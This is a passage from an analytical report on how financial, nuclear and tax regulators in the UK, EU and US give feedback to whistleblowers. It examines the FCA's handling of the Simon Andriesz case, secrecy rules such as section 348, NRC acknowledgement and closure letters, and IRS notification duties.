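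This is only a partial contrast with the other cases. A better contrast would be a whistleblower whom the FCA kept informed, who was satisfied and who kept helping it. Such people may well exist, but complaint files would not include them.

### Simon Andriesz

The best-known recent case involving the FCA is that of Simon Andriesz, a former managing director at the brokerage BGC Group. He complained mainly that the FCA had not protected him from retaliation, and partly about how it communicated with him.

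Much of the published chronology comes from Andriesz and his supporters. *The Simon Andriesz Story; and the Role of the Financial Conduct Authority* (Transparency Task Force, 2026) gives his own account on a campaign group's website. *The Death of a Whistleblower Who Warned the FBI About Howard Lutnick* (Cummins, 2026) adds dates from arbitration and FBI records. *We have to take difficult decisions with whistleblowers, says FCA boss* (Norman, 2026) is a news report on the FCA's response.

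| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to January 2017 | Andriesz works for BGC | Cummins |
| 2016 | He makes a formal complaint | Cummins |
| February 2021 | FBI agents interview him | Cummins |
| October 2023 | City AM reports his warning to the FCA's chief executive about "extreme retaliation" | Transparency Task Force |
| June 2024 | Arbitrators order BGC Financial to pay him $500,000 and dismiss his claims against the other parties | Cummins |
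| January 2026 | His FBI file becomes public | Transparency Task Force |
| July 2026 | The BBC broadcasts a programme about his case | Transparency Task Force |
| September 2026 | He dies | Norman |

Andriesz said he had repeatedly told the FCA, including its chief executive Nikhil Rathi, that the retaliation was getting worse and that his family was in crisis. In his view, the FCA took no effective action to protect him. According to Transparency Task Force, the FCA did issue a supervision order requiring the firm, BGC, to change its practices, but the order carried no financial penalty.

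In one reply, an FCA official wrongly told Andriesz that he no longer qualified for legal protection as a whistleblower because his identity had become known. The FCA later accepted that he was still protected, apologised, and promised more guidance and training for its whistleblowing team. A mistake like this can do more harm than no reply, because someone who believes the law no longer protects them may stop cooperating or settle a claim they could have won. An agency that gives whistleblowers more feedback must therefore also make sure that the staff who write to them know the law.

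By the time of the BBC programme, Andriesz had been in a long legal fight with his former employer, and his FBI file had just become public. The record therefore does not support the simple explanation that an unanswered report drove him to the press. Norman reports that Andriesz also criticised the American authorities, although one of them, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had given him a whistleblower award. The commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, separately imposed a $3 million sanction on the firm. These actions did not settle his grievance, perhaps because neither dealt with the retaliation he described.

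The case probably got much of its press attention because of whom he accused. Andriesz reportedly told the FBI that Howard Lutnick, a former BGC chief executive who later became US commerce secretary, had undeclared business ties with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lutnick has denied any personal or professional relationship with Epstein.

JOE.ie's *MPs call for investigation following death of Epstein whistleblower* (2026) cites a BBC report that Andriesz died in Thailand. Press reports have described the death as a suicide, but they are not an official finding and do not establish that the FCA's conduct contributed to it.

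The criticism that followed concerned the FCA's treatment of whistleblowers in general. Professional Adviser's *FCA annual meeting dominated by whistleblower handling criticism* (2026) reports that about 900 industry participants and members of the public attended the FCA's annual meeting on 6 October 2026, where Andriesz's death was the first subject after the introductions. Some people at the meeting had grievances of their own. Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked* reports that a group of MPs called for an independent investigation the same day.

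Paul Carlier and George Patellis complained to the FCA within a month of each other in 2015, without knowing of each other's cases. In a statement published by Transparency Task Force, Carlier says that they met years later and found they had made broadly the same allegations, including that the FCA had failed to investigate their reports. Their allegations are contested and cannot establish how the FCA usually behaves, but they illustrate how distrust can spread. A whistleblower who gets no explanation may blame bad luck or a weak case at first, then begin to distrust the regulator after meeting someone with the same story.

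Carlier and Patellis had been complaining for more than a decade, so they do not fit the model in which a public scandal finally moves people who had resigned themselves to silence to speak. The case might instead change the behaviour of employees who saw the headlines and have not yet reported anything. Nobody has measured whether it made them less willing to approach the FCA.

Rathi gave the FCA's account to Parliament's Treasury Committee a week after the meeting. He said that "difficult decisions" have to be taken with some whistleblowers and that it was important to reflect on how the FCA had communicated with Andriesz. According to Norman, Rathi also told the committee that the FCA had improved its feedback in recent years. Andriesz had mainly asked for protection, which better feedback would not have provided.

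A fuller account should come from a review by Lea Paterson, one of the FCA's independent non-executive directors. Its terms, published on 2 November, cover the FCA's handling of Andriesz's reports and of his concerns about retaliation, from 2017 or earlier to the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *FCA Expands Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026) notes that the FCA had planned to publish the findings in early 2027. The FCA now expects to publish a progress update in January and the final report in spring, because the review has a wider remit and years of records to examine. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Whistleblower's death leads to day of reckoning for UK regulator* reports that critics called for an external inquiry.

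The public has therefore received a date for the next update and a reason for the delay, without learning what the review has found. The whistleblower who asked for quarterly updates about money laundering received no such date or reason.

### Arturo Béjar and Meta

At technology companies, too, people have testified publicly after raising concerns internally. Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook until 2015, returned in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram. In October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and other senior managers about harm to teenagers. Internal surveys had found that many young users were receiving unwanted sexual advances, and Béjar argued that the company's usual measures missed most of what they experienced.

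Béjar told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that Zuckerberg did not reply, that Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, sent a sympathetic response, and that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, met him. Béjar left soon afterwards and went public two years later, saying that the company had still not dealt with the problem. Meta responded that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families.

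Two of the executives did answer Béjar, although people often describe this as a case of ignored warnings. He said they did not change the product. His case therefore supports the view that courteous replies are not enough when the whistleblower can see that the problem continues. Béjar was unusually able to see this because he understood the company's data and could check the app himself. An employee who reports a hidden flaw to a regulator usually cannot see whether it has been fixed, and so depends much more on what the regulator tells them.

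His warnings also went to the company responsible for the problem rather than to a regulator. A regulator can truthfully explain that it has no power to act or that another agency does, but Meta could change Instagram whenever it chose. The two-year gap makes it hard to know what led Béjar to testify. On the day he sent his email, another former employee, Frances Haugen, was telling the Senate about Facebook's effects on children, so he had a prominent example of what public testimony could achieve.

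## What an agency may tell a whistleblower without harming an investigation

An agency can safely tell almost any whistleblower that it has received their report, but it could ruin a case by revealing when investigators will search the firm's offices. Most feedback falls between these extremes. How much harm it can do depends on what the agency reveals, who else might hear it and whether the case is still open.

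### How disclosure can do harm

Feedback that tips off a firm usually reaches it through the whistleblower, who may confide in a colleague, mention the investigation during a dispute with a manager or leave the agency's letter where somebody sees it. A fraudster could also pose as a whistleblower and report their own firm anonymously to find out whether the agency was already investigating it, so an agency that can't check identities has a reason to give everyone the same answer.

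A reply can also expose the source, for example if it goes to a work email address. In 2015 the FCA replied to all whistleblowers who had left contact details unless it thought a reply would undermine their anonymity, according to its *How we handle disclosures from whistleblowers* (2015). If a reply reveals that an inspection is coming, the employee may give themselves away by not looking surprised.

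A whistleblower may later have to testify. If investigators tell them what a colleague said or which documents turned up, the whistleblower's memory may change to match without their noticing. Even if it doesn't, a defence lawyer can suggest that it did. This is a reason to keep evidence from a potential witness, but it doesn't apply to routine facts such as which team has the case.

Investigators often find nothing wrong, but if news of an investigation gets out, a firm can still lose customers or a manager can lose their job. The FCA's *Information we can share* gives damage to reputations as one reason why the regulator doesn't usually reveal its investigations. When the FCA refused a request for information, it added that the firm would suffer this damage without due process or a chance to comment.

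News of an investigation can also move a listed company's share price. A whistleblower who heard it before the public could sell shares or warn a friend, so a regulator that shared the news early could enable the insider trading it is supposed to police.

The FCA is also concerned that firms would volunteer less information if they thought it might get out. The agency would then have to use its legal powers more often, which leads to delays and disputes. This is a good argument for protecting a firm's documents, but a much weaker one for refusing to say that a case has closed.

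### What an agency can say at each stage

The table shows how these risks apply to eight messages about the loan company, ordered roughly from least to most revealing. It describes a typical case, and a very small firm or a criminal inquiry would call for more caution.

| Message | Main risks while the case is open | Risks after it closes |
|---|---|---|
| "We have your report." | Exposing the source if someone else sees the message | The same |
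| "The consumer lending team has it." | Few, unless the team's name reveals a criminal inquiry | Few |
| "This is within our powers." | Almost none | Almost none |
| "We have finished our assessment." | Implies an investigation if the case stays open | Almost none |
| "We have opened an investigation." | Tipping off, reputation, share price | Reputation |
| "We asked the firm for its loan files." | Tipping off, exposing the source, influencing testimony | Exposing the source, revealing methods |
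| "We told the firm to correct its rates." | Reputation, share price, influencing testimony | Reputation, and share price until the news is public |
| "We acted because the files showed overcharging." | Influencing testimony, revealing the firm's information | Revealing the firm's information |

An agency can nearly always tell a whistleblower that it has received the report, which team is responsible for it and what the limits of the agency's powers are, because these are mostly facts about the agency itself. It is harder to say whether an investigation exists. The FCA usually says it can neither confirm nor deny an investigation, even when there is none. If it denied investigations that did not exist, people would take a refusal to answer as confirmation.

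Closing a case removes only some of the risks. The firm can no longer hide evidence from investigators, unless a related investigation is still running. But the whistleblower may still work there, and an innocent manager may still not want colleagues to know that a regulator investigated them. The risk to testimony lasts until any trial or appeal is over, which may be long after the agency closes the case.

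An agency therefore has good reason to wait until a case closes to give its fullest explanation. This is hard on whistleblowers whose cases stay open for years, and nothing in the table justifies withholding messages that wouldn't harm the investigation in the meantime.

### Section 348 and the FCA's new interpretation

Some legal limits apply regardless of the risk in a particular case. *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 348* (2000) makes information confidential if it relates to anyone's business or other affairs and the FCA received it while carrying out its functions. The FCA cannot disclose it without the consent of both the person who supplied it and the person it concerns, unless an exception applies. The ban also covers individual employees, and breaking it is a criminal offence, as the FCA notes when it refuses requests for information. Staff who write to whistleblowers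 therefore have a personal reason to be careful.

The section doesn't protect information that is already lawfully public, or a summary from which nobody could learn anything about a particular person. It also covers only information the FCA received. According to the FCA's guidance, that excludes information it created, including its opinion on whether a firm is complying with the rules and its decisions about how to make inquiries.

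The loan case shows where the line falls. The last of these statements is invented:

- "The firm's website showed contradictory rates." Anyone could see this, so it is not confidential.
- "We told the firm to correct them." The FCA created this instruction, so section 348 does not obviously cover it.
- "The firm's records show that it overcharged 300 customers." The FCA received this from the firm, so it needs consent or an exception.

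The line is less clear in practice, because the FCA's own conclusions can reveal what a firm told it. For example, "We found no breach after reading the customer files" gives the FCA's opinion but also reveals something about the files.

The FCA can rarely rely on a firm's consent to tell a whistleblower what happened, because asking for that consent would reveal to the firm that there was a whistleblower.

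The FCA also has its own policy for information that section 348 doesn't cover. The Complaints Commissioner described this policy in March 2026, saying that the FCA will not normally disclose continuing action without the firm's agreement. The FCA can change the policy at any time, unlike section 348, which only Parliament can change.

Whistleblowers may find it hard to tell whether the law or an agency's own policy prevents disclosure. In a case the Complaints Commissioner (2022) described, the FCA told a complainant that discussing its contact with a firm would be a crime, and that its policy was not normally to disclose whether it had acted. It promised feedback only once any action was complete and the case had closed.

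Six months later, the FCA concluded that section 348 allowed it to give whistleblowers more detail when a case closed about the steps it had taken, its reasons for acting or not acting, and the outcome. It had reconsidered the section after its survey of whistleblowers found widespread dissatisfaction. The FCA argued that whistleblowers needed the extra detail to have confidence in the regulator, and that their confidence would help it do its job.

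That argument resembles an exception in the next section of the Act, which permits some disclosures that help a public body carry out its functions. The FCA did not name the exception or explain its legal reasoning in its announcement. Parliament had not loosened the rule for whistleblowers. The 2023 amendments to section 348 concerned people who manage write-down orders, a procedure for insurers in financial trouble.

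If the FCA's new interpretation is correct, the FCA could legally have told whistleblowers more than it did. But it still promised only "as much information as the law allows", and A&O Shearman's *The listener of last resort* soon named section 348 as an obstacle for the FCA, on top of the data protection and confidentiality duties that any employer has.

### What changed after 2023

The FCA has changed its letters to whistleblowers. Its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) describes "Enhanced Final Feedback", a letter sent when a case closes that explains which steps the FCA took or did not take, and why. The FCA still gives no regular substantive updates before then, and its guidance still rules out sharing confidential information about supervision or enforcement.

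There is much less evidence that the letters have increased trust. In *Strengthening trust*, Lindsay Nicholls (2025), who manages whistleblowing at the FCA, says a set of changes that included the letters is "already making a difference", and reports that whistleblowers' information led to direct action 908 times in the year to March 2025.

Only 149 of those 908 actions came from reports the FCA had received that year, which are the only ones it would have counted before. The rest came from older reports, because the FCA had just started counting every case it closed during the year and was also clearing a backlog. The next year's total was 523. A rise in actions also doesn't show that a regulator is explaining itself better.

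Nicholls also mentions that reports rose from 551 in the first half of 2024 to 596 in the first half of 2025. Reports then rose faster, up 22% to 1,375 in the year to March 2026, according to the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The FCA interprets both this increase and the 68% of whistleblowers who gave their contact details as signs of continued trust.

Older figures make both claims look doubtful:

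| Period | Reports or whistleblowers | Share who identified themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,367 people | About two-thirds |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | 1,086 reports | Not compared here |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 1,131 reports | About 68% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,375 reports | 68% |

Reports rose by only 4% between the year before the 2023 announcement and 2024/25. The latest total is about the same as in 2014, when the FCA gave little feedback, although it may have counted reports differently then. The share of people willing to identify themselves has hardly changed in more than a decade. Most new whistleblowers have never received a closing letter from the FCA, so the letters could influence them only by reputation. A scandal, a publicity campaign or more misconduct could equally have caused the rise.

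Someone asked the FCA under freedom of information law for its evaluation of the changes, or for confirmation that it had never done one. The FCA (2026) answered in January with three documents. One was Nicholls's note, which contains no information on what recipients thought of the letters. In another, the FCA argued that it had to withhold details of its internal process because they would reveal its supervisory tactics and help firms get around them. That is a reasonable concern about the process, but a count of satisfied and dissatisfied recipients would not reveal any tactics.

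In 2025/26, 58% of the cases the FCA closed had led to no direct action. Nearly all of these were categorised as "Report informed our work", which covers anything from a report that gave a useful clue to one that is only stored in a database. A whistleblower would learn little from that phrase alone. The new letters will be most helpful if the FCA uses them to explain which checks it made and why it stopped there.

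### The European duty to give feedback

In the European Union, feedback is a legal duty. Under the directive on whistleblowing that the European Union adopted in 2019, member states must make sure that recipient agencies do the following:

| Duty | Time limit | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Seven days | Not if the whistleblower objects or it could reveal their identity |
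| Give feedback | Three months, or six in justified cases | None stated in the article |
| Tell the whistleblower about a transfer to another agency | Without delay | Applies when the first agency lacks the power to act |
| Communicate the final outcome of an investigation | None | Follows procedures in national law |

National law may let an agency close a case because the breach is clearly minor or the report repeats an old one. An agency that does so must notify the whistleblower and give reasons. Agencies must also publish what kind of feedback they give and when, so whistleblowers know in advance how long a wait is normal.

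The European Union's definition of feedback includes action that the agency plans to take, so the duty applies while a case is still open. The introduction to the EU rules lists the launch of an investigation as an example of what an agency should tell a whistleblower. The FCA and the SEC normally refuse to reveal this. European lawmakers evidently thought agencies could often tell one person about an investigation without ruining it.

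The directive leaves room for secrecy. It protects the identity of people under investigation while the inquiry lasts, and it doesn't override national rules on criminal procedure. Its introductory passages mention findings only as something an agency might "possibly" share, and they preserve existing limits on publishing decisions in financial regulation. They also state that feedback on reports made inside a company should not prejudice an inquiry or affect the rights of the accused. A cautious agency could probably meet the three-month limit for feedback with a short message that discloses no evidence.

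The lawmakers wrote that informing whistleblowers builds trust and makes unnecessary public disclosures less likely, as critics of silent regulators also claim. They gave avoiding such disclosures as one reason for the time limits. These passages show what the lawmakers expected but contain no data on whether it happened.

Under the directive, a whistleblower who has reported to an agency can also gain legal protection for going public if "no appropriate action was taken" within the three- or six-month deadline. People can go public immediately and still be protected if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an agency would bring retaliation or have little chance of success, perhaps because the agency is colluding with the wrongdoer. Some countries have separate laws on freedom of expression that also protect people who go directly to the press.

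The deadline rule depends on whether the agency has acted, so a missing reply is not enough by itself. Suppose an employee in an EU country reports a lender and hears nothing for four months. If the agency has ignored the report, the employee can go to a newspaper and keep their protection. If it has been investigating diligently without telling them, they may not be protected, even though they can't tell the two situations apart. The rules on danger and retaliation require only reasonable grounds for belief, but the deadline rule doesn't contain those words. A court might still be lenient towards someone the agency hadn't kept informed.

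Feedback would help the employee judge that legal risk, but it would not by itself determine whether they could go public. If an agency replied on time but took no appropriate action, the employee could still do so. The agency could also decide after a proper assessment that the breach was minor and close the case. Under the introductory passages, that may be appropriate even if the whistleblower strongly disagrees.

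### Confidential investigations at the SEC

The SEC gives whistleblowers less information than the European rules or the FCA's new letters do. The SEC says its enforcement staff neither confirm nor deny an investigation unless the agency brings charges. Staff can close an investigation at any point without recommending action. A whistleblower whose tip led to two years of work and no charges may therefore never learn that anyone investigated it.

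The SEC concedes that its silence can be frustrating. Protecting the investigation is a strong reason for silence while a case is open, but a much weaker one after the case closes. The privacy of the people involved still justifies keeping the evidence secret then, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the whistleblower that staff have finished with the tip.

People whom the SEC plans to charge get far more information than whistleblowers do. They may receive a Wells notice, which explains the proposed charges and invites a response. Cooley's *Updated SEC Enforcement Manual Emphasizes Engagement and Transparency* (2026) reports that the SEC's manual now directs staff to be "forthcoming" with these people about the investigative file and to make reasonable efforts to let them see it. Unlike a whistleblower, they need the evidence to defend themselves. But once the SEC has shown suspects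 its file, the risk of tipping them off is no longer a convincing reason to tell the whistleblower nothing. The risks to testimony and the share price are better reasons, but neither would stop the agency from sending a short notice that the case was still active.

People who report to the SEC also have money at stake. The agency pays whistleblower awards of 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. It posts a notice of each such case online, and whistleblowers then have 90 days to apply. As a courtesy, staff may contact whistleblowers they have worked with, but whistleblowers are responsible for finding the right notice. Katz and Filoromo, the lawyers who criticised the SEC in Bloomberg Law, warn that people can miss an award because nobody told them that their tip had contributed to a case. They want a portal that shows basic case information and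 a contact person, and they argue that this is compatible with keeping investigations confidential.

### Substitutes for disclosure

When an agency can't tell a whistleblower what it did, an independent person could review the file and say only whether the agency handled the case reasonably. The Complaints Commissioner already does this for some people who complain about the FCA. This avoids most of the risks because the reviewer can give the same answer whether the agency fined the firm or found nothing wrong. It also keeps the firm's information secret, since section 348 binds anyone who gets it from the FCA, including the Commissioner.

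A reader can also help evidence reach the agency. The Complaints Commissioner (2026) tried to do this by asking a whistleblower for consent to pass information to the FCA.

This kind of review has weaknesses as a routine substitute. It usually comes late, and the complaints scheme may exclude whistleblowers who were not personally affected by the wrongdoing. The whistleblower also has to trust the reader's conclusion without the details needed to check it. As one remedy, the reader could examine a random sample of closed files each year and publish the share that the agency had handled badly. Whistleblowers who never complained could then see how reliable the agency was and that the reader was willing to criticise it.

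Telling whistleblowers early that their report will not be taken forward is less risky than giving other feedback, because there is no investigation to protect. In 2023 the FCA said it would aim to tell whistleblowers sooner when it could not take their report forward.

Prompt refusals can suggest to the remaining whistleblowers that their reports are being investigated. Suppose an agency receives 100 reports, rejects 60 and investigates 40. If it notifies all 60 people within two months, anyone who has heard nothing by the third month can work out that an investigation is open. If it has notified only 20 of them by then, 80 people are still waiting and only half of their reports are under investigation, so hearing nothing is much weaker evidence of one. An agency could create this uncertainty by sending refusals at irregular intervals. For most reports the clue is probably harmless, because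 the firm can't see who has received a letter. It matters more if the firm might have planted the report. Refusals based only on the agency's powers carry less risk, since they don't show whether the agency believes the allegation.

Anonymised examples can show the public what happens to reports without identifying anyone. The FCA has described a report that a foreign exchange firm was aggressively signing up UK customers before it had authorisation. The FCA raised this with the firm, which withdrew its application. A reader learns what the whistleblower alleged, what the regulator did and how the case ended. Other examples are too vague to be useful. One in the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) says only that a whistleblower's information revealed serious issues at a firm and that the FCA acted to prevent harm.

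Examples can't replace an individual reply. Section 348 allows a summary only if nobody could use it to learn about a particular person or firm, and a whistleblower who receives a summary of their own case already knows which firm it concerns. Agencies also tend to choose their successes as examples, which show what can happen to a report but not how often it happens.

Statistics can fill that gap if agencies publish them properly. *Deaf Ears* (Worth, 2022) describes a study by Protect of the UK bodies that must report each year on what they did with whistleblowers' information. Only 27 of the 69 had published the data, and many of the descriptions were generic. Worth also notes that the FCA took "significant action" on only three of the 1,041 reports it received in 2021/22, though it was still assessing most of them when it published that figure. Publishing the final outcomes of each year's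 reports, and how long they took, would give whistleblowers a fairer idea of how likely a report is to lead to action.

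## Agencies with a legal or written duty to reply

Three American agencies have a duty to tell whistleblowers more than the FCA and the SEC do while a case is open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, sends letters at set stages under its own written procedures. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has been required by law since 2019 to notify whistleblowers of certain steps. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which receives disclosures from federal employees, must show many of them the resulting investigation report and let them comment on it.

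All three schemes show that a government can put a duty to reply in writing, but evidence that replying increases trust in an agency is much harder to find. The NRC has some because it surveyed its whistleblowers before and after its letters became routine.

### One report at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Suppose a technician at a nuclear plant tells an NRC inspector that workers are testing a backup pump incorrectly. Under the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the inspector should write the report down and pass it to a coordinator within five days. A review board normally meets within 30 days to judge how serious the problem is and decide who will check it. The technician should then receive these letters:

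| Letter | Normal timing | What the technician learns |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 30 days of the report | How the NRC understands the concern, how far it can protect the technician's identity, and whom to contact |
| Status letter | At least every 180 days while the case is open | The status of each open concern |
| Closure letter | When the review ends | What staff checked, what they concluded about each concern, and the facts behind the conclusion |
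| Reply to an objection | Within 30 days of the objection | What the NRC has done about it |

The acknowledgement letter is more useful than a reference number because it restates the technician's concerns. Travers (1999) explains in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Allegation Program from Review of Survey Forms* that the NRC also uses the letter to ask the whistleblower to correct any mistakes before staff spend time on the case. In one of the FCA cases, the whistleblower thought they had reported a breach of the rules, while the FCA thought they wanted help with an employment dispute. A letter like the NRC's could reveal such a misunderstanding in the first month.

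The company that runs the plant may do much of the checking. NRC staff should ask it for information whenever possible and appropriate, because it is responsible for safety and has immediate access to the pump and the people who test it. Before doing so, they should make reasonable efforts to tell the technician. They generally do not ask the company if that would expose the technician or compromise an investigation, or if the accused managers would receive the request. An urgent danger to safety can override these limits.

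POGO, an American watchdog group, objected in a letter to the NRC that a company has an inherent conflict of interest when it investigates its own management's failures. The closure letter gives the technician a partial check on this because it should describe the company's response, what the NRC did to verify it, and the NRC's own conclusion. The technician can then see whether anyone besides their employer investigated.

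The NRC can also use a closure letter to confirm that the technician's facts were right even if it found no violation, for example when workers skipped a step that the rules did not require. Many of the Australian officials surveyed underestimated how much whistleblowers wanted their complaints confirmed. Such a letter gives whistleblowers some of that confirmation without finding fault with the company.

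If the technician thinks the answer is wrong or incomplete, the review board has to meet again. The technician can also decline all letters, and the NRC respects this so that unwanted contact does not put people off using the programme again. Callers who will not give their name can phone back to ask about progress, and can prove they made the original call with a code word agreed in advance or a detail only they would know.

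### What the NRC keeps back

The NRC normally does not tell a company whether a particular person is a whistleblower. Inspectors write up a problem without mentioning that anyone reported it, and only staff who need to know the whistleblower's identity should learn it. But the NRC warns whistleblowers that it may have to identify them, for example because of a court order, an urgent safety problem or an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing.

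Retaliation cases are different because the NRC cannot investigate why a company punished a whistleblower without naming that person. Of the retaliation complaints from 2024 that had enough initial evidence to proceed, about a quarter had closed by April 2025. In 83% of the closed cases, the whistleblower had withdrawn before the NRC reached a conclusion, according to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The NRC does not give their reasons for withdrawing, but regular letters evidently did not keep them in the process.

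The letters are much less informative when a case involves suspected wrongdoing. If the technician had alleged that workers falsified the pump's test records, he or she would learn from a status letter only that the review was in progress. If investigators confirmed the allegation and the NRC was planning to penalise the company, the technician could not normally learn the result until the company had. Prosecutors can delay the closure letter further by taking up the case.

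The NRC has separate rules for security concerns. If a concern might reveal a weakness shared by several plants, the closure letter repeats the concern but gives no evaluation or conclusion. For less sensitive concerns, the whistleblower learns more. Staff choose the level of secrecy by assuming that the concern is true, whatever they later find. This is sensible because if the NRC withheld details only after confirming a weakness, a vague letter would reveal that the weakness was real.

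The NRC discloses when it is reviewing reports about a plant, whereas the FCA and the SEC would normally refuse to confirm that they were looking into a named firm. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists how many reports from outside the agency it was still evaluating at each plant in June 2026, including one at Browns Ferry and five at Palisades.

This openness may be safer in nuclear regulation than in finance. NRC inspectors can still test a pump after the company learns of a concern about it, but a bank that learns of a concern about its records may be able to destroy them. Under its own rules, the NRC often takes technical concerns straight to the company but is much more guarded when it suspects deliberate wrongdoing. An agency that mostly investigates fraud could copy the NRC's timetable more safely than the content of its letters.

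### What whistleblowers thought of the letters

In 1993, people who had reported to the NRC complained that it communicated poorly, handled reports slowly and sent concerns back to the company. They also feared that their identities would be revealed. Before September 1994, staff did not consistently acknowledge reports in writing. The NRC then began requiring acknowledgements, status letters after 180 days, and closure letters that explained its findings.

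Travers describes two surveys of randomly chosen whistleblowers. The new letters came too late to affect most cases in the 1995 survey, so that survey serves as a rough baseline.

| | December 1995 | December 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 45 of 145 | 44 of 150 |
| Favourable | 26 (58%) | 27 (61%) |
| Most common complaint | The NRC was slow | The findings or the quality of the investigation were wrong |
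| Average time to close a technical case | 248 days | 145 days |
| Average time to close a wrongdoing case | 472 days | 354 days |

The share of favourable replies hardly changed. So few people replied that, even if they were typical, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 17 percentage points to a rise of about 24. The surveys therefore cannot show whether whistleblowers as a whole became more satisfied.

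The complaints changed more clearly. Slowness was no longer the most common complaint, and nobody in 1997 said the NRC had improperly revealed their identity. But the NRC had also retrained its staff and was closing technical cases in about 40% less time. The letters may have helped, but these surveys cannot separate their effect from that of quicker investigations.

The most common complaint in 1997 was that the NRC had reached the wrong conclusion or investigated badly. Travers expected this, because staff did not substantiate about 65% of allegations. These complaints suggest that explaining a decision does not make people accept it, which supports the view that whistleblowers care mainly about action. They may also mean the letters worked as intended, since people can only dispute findings they have seen.

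Few whistleblowers raised their objections without being asked. NRC coordinators estimated that only 2% got in touch after a closure letter, although the letter invited questions. In the 1997 survey, 17 people were critical, which is 11% of everyone who received a form, even counting all those who did not reply as content. A lack of complaints about closure letters therefore does not show that people are satisfied with them.

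Asking for objections also improved some investigations. Staff could match 16 of the 17 critical replies to particular cases, and four of those cases needed further review, partly because a whistleblower had provided new information. The gain was modest, since most of the other replies repeated the original complaint or criticised the NRC in general.

Another weakness of these surveys, which the NRC later noted, was that some people received the form as much as a year after their closure letter. From October 2000, the NRC tried to fix this by sending a one-page questionnaire with every closure letter for a year. Baker (2002), in *Status of Allegation Program*, reports early results. Whistleblowers thought that staff were professional and replied on time, but that the letters needed to address their concerns more clearly and better explain the NRC's review and conclusions. The NRC had been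 writing explanatory letters for more than five years by then, so a duty to give reasons evidently does not guarantee clear ones.

The NRC stopped the surveys in October 2002. According to its *Status of Allegation Program*, few people had replied and their answers were leading to little change. The results the NRC published before then cover how people felt it had treated them, but not whether they would report again or whether any of them went to the press.

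### Whether the NRC keeps its promises

A promise to reply can damage trust if the agency often breaks it. In 2002 the NRC aimed to acknowledge 90% of reports within 30 days and all of them within 45. It says it met these goals in every case but one.

In that case, a whistleblower had written to an inspector who was temporarily working elsewhere, and staff mistook the letter for a routine document because of its envelope. Nobody noticed the mistake until the whistleblower asked the inspectors based at the plant whether they knew about it. The review board met 101 days late. The NRC apologised and changed how it handled post for absent staff. A whistleblower who expects an acknowledgement may catch this kind of mistake.

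The NRC also closed cases fairly quickly. In its 2002 fiscal year, it closed 83% of technical cases within 150 days, and only one of the 467 took longer than 360 days. Annual audits of whether staff had responded to every issue the whistleblower raised found one failure among 76 cases in 2001 and none among 60 in 2002. However, the NRC was auditing its own letters, and Baker's early survey results suggest that some recipients would have judged them more strictly.

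The NRC's record on protecting identities has been less consistent. In an earlier memo, it admitted that staff had accidentally revealed whistleblowers' identities several times in twelve months. It then reported no confirmed improper disclosures in any year from 1999 to 2002. Those years include the period when the letters were routine, so frequent correspondence does not have to expose people. The NRC's performance goals at the time covered identities, deadlines and the quality of its answers. None covered whether a letter had tipped off a company, so meeting the goals does not show that the letters never harmed an investigation.

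### Why the number of reports proves little

Reports to the NRC increased in 1996 and 1997, soon after it introduced the letters, but fell by 23% in the 1998 fiscal year, although the NRC was still sending the letters. This drop makes it harder to attribute the earlier increase to them. The number of reports declined from 2015 until 2021, when it began to rise. The NRC received 268 reports in 2023 and 261 in 2024.

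The NRC attributed the fall in reports in the late 1990s to companies handling concerns better, so that fewer employees needed to go to the regulator. It still treats an unusually high number of reports from a plant as a possible sign that employees are afraid to speak up inside the plant. In 2024 it received many reports about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, and it confirmed that the plant's operations department had a problem of this kind.

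The FCA, by contrast, presents a rise in reports as a sign that whistleblowers trust it. A regulator may receive more reports because employees trust it or because they have stopped trusting their employers, so the total is a poor measure of trust.

The quality of reports is also hard to interpret. From 2020 to 2024, the NRC confirmed an average of about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about other users of nuclear materials. It sends the same kinds of letters to both groups of whistleblowers, so the letters do not explain the gap. The NRC has not tested whether people who receive a good explanation send better reports later.

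### Tax secrecy and the 2019 law

The IRS faced a stricter legal obstacle than the NRC. Section 6103 of the US tax code makes information about a taxpayer confidential, including whether the IRS is examining their return, and staff who break this rule can go to prison. For a long time, an accountant who reported that their employer was hiding income could learn little more from the IRS than whether their reward claim was still open. These claims can stay open for years, because the IRS pays rewards out of the money it collects and usually waits until the taxpayer can no longer contest the bill.

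The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 added an exception for whistleblowers. The IRS must now notify the accountant at two points:

- within 60 days of referring the case for an audit or examination
- within 60 days of the employer making a tax payment that relates to the accountant's information

The accountant can also write to ask what stage the case has reached and, if the IRS has decided on a reward in a large case, why it chose that amount. The IRS can refuse if answering would seriously impair tax administration. The Act also allows, but does not require, the IRS to share some of the employer's tax information with the accountant if it needs their help to work out what the employer owes.

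Telling a whistleblower about a referral is close to saying "We have opened an investigation," the message that the FCA and the SEC most want to avoid. Congress reduced the risk by requiring the whistleblower to keep the information secret too. A whistleblower who passes on what the IRS disclosed under the exception to taxpayer confidentiality can face the same criminal penalties as an official who leaks it. This kind of rule lets agencies share information instead of staying silent, but whistleblowers may find it harder to get advice or to speak publicly about the case later.

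If the IRS never refers the case for an audit, or an audit produces no payment, neither 60-day deadline applies. The accountant may still get a decision on their reward claim, but until then they have to ask for news. As the earlier Bayes' rule example suggests, an accountant who knows about the 60-day rule and hears nothing for two years can reasonably suspect that no audit has begun.

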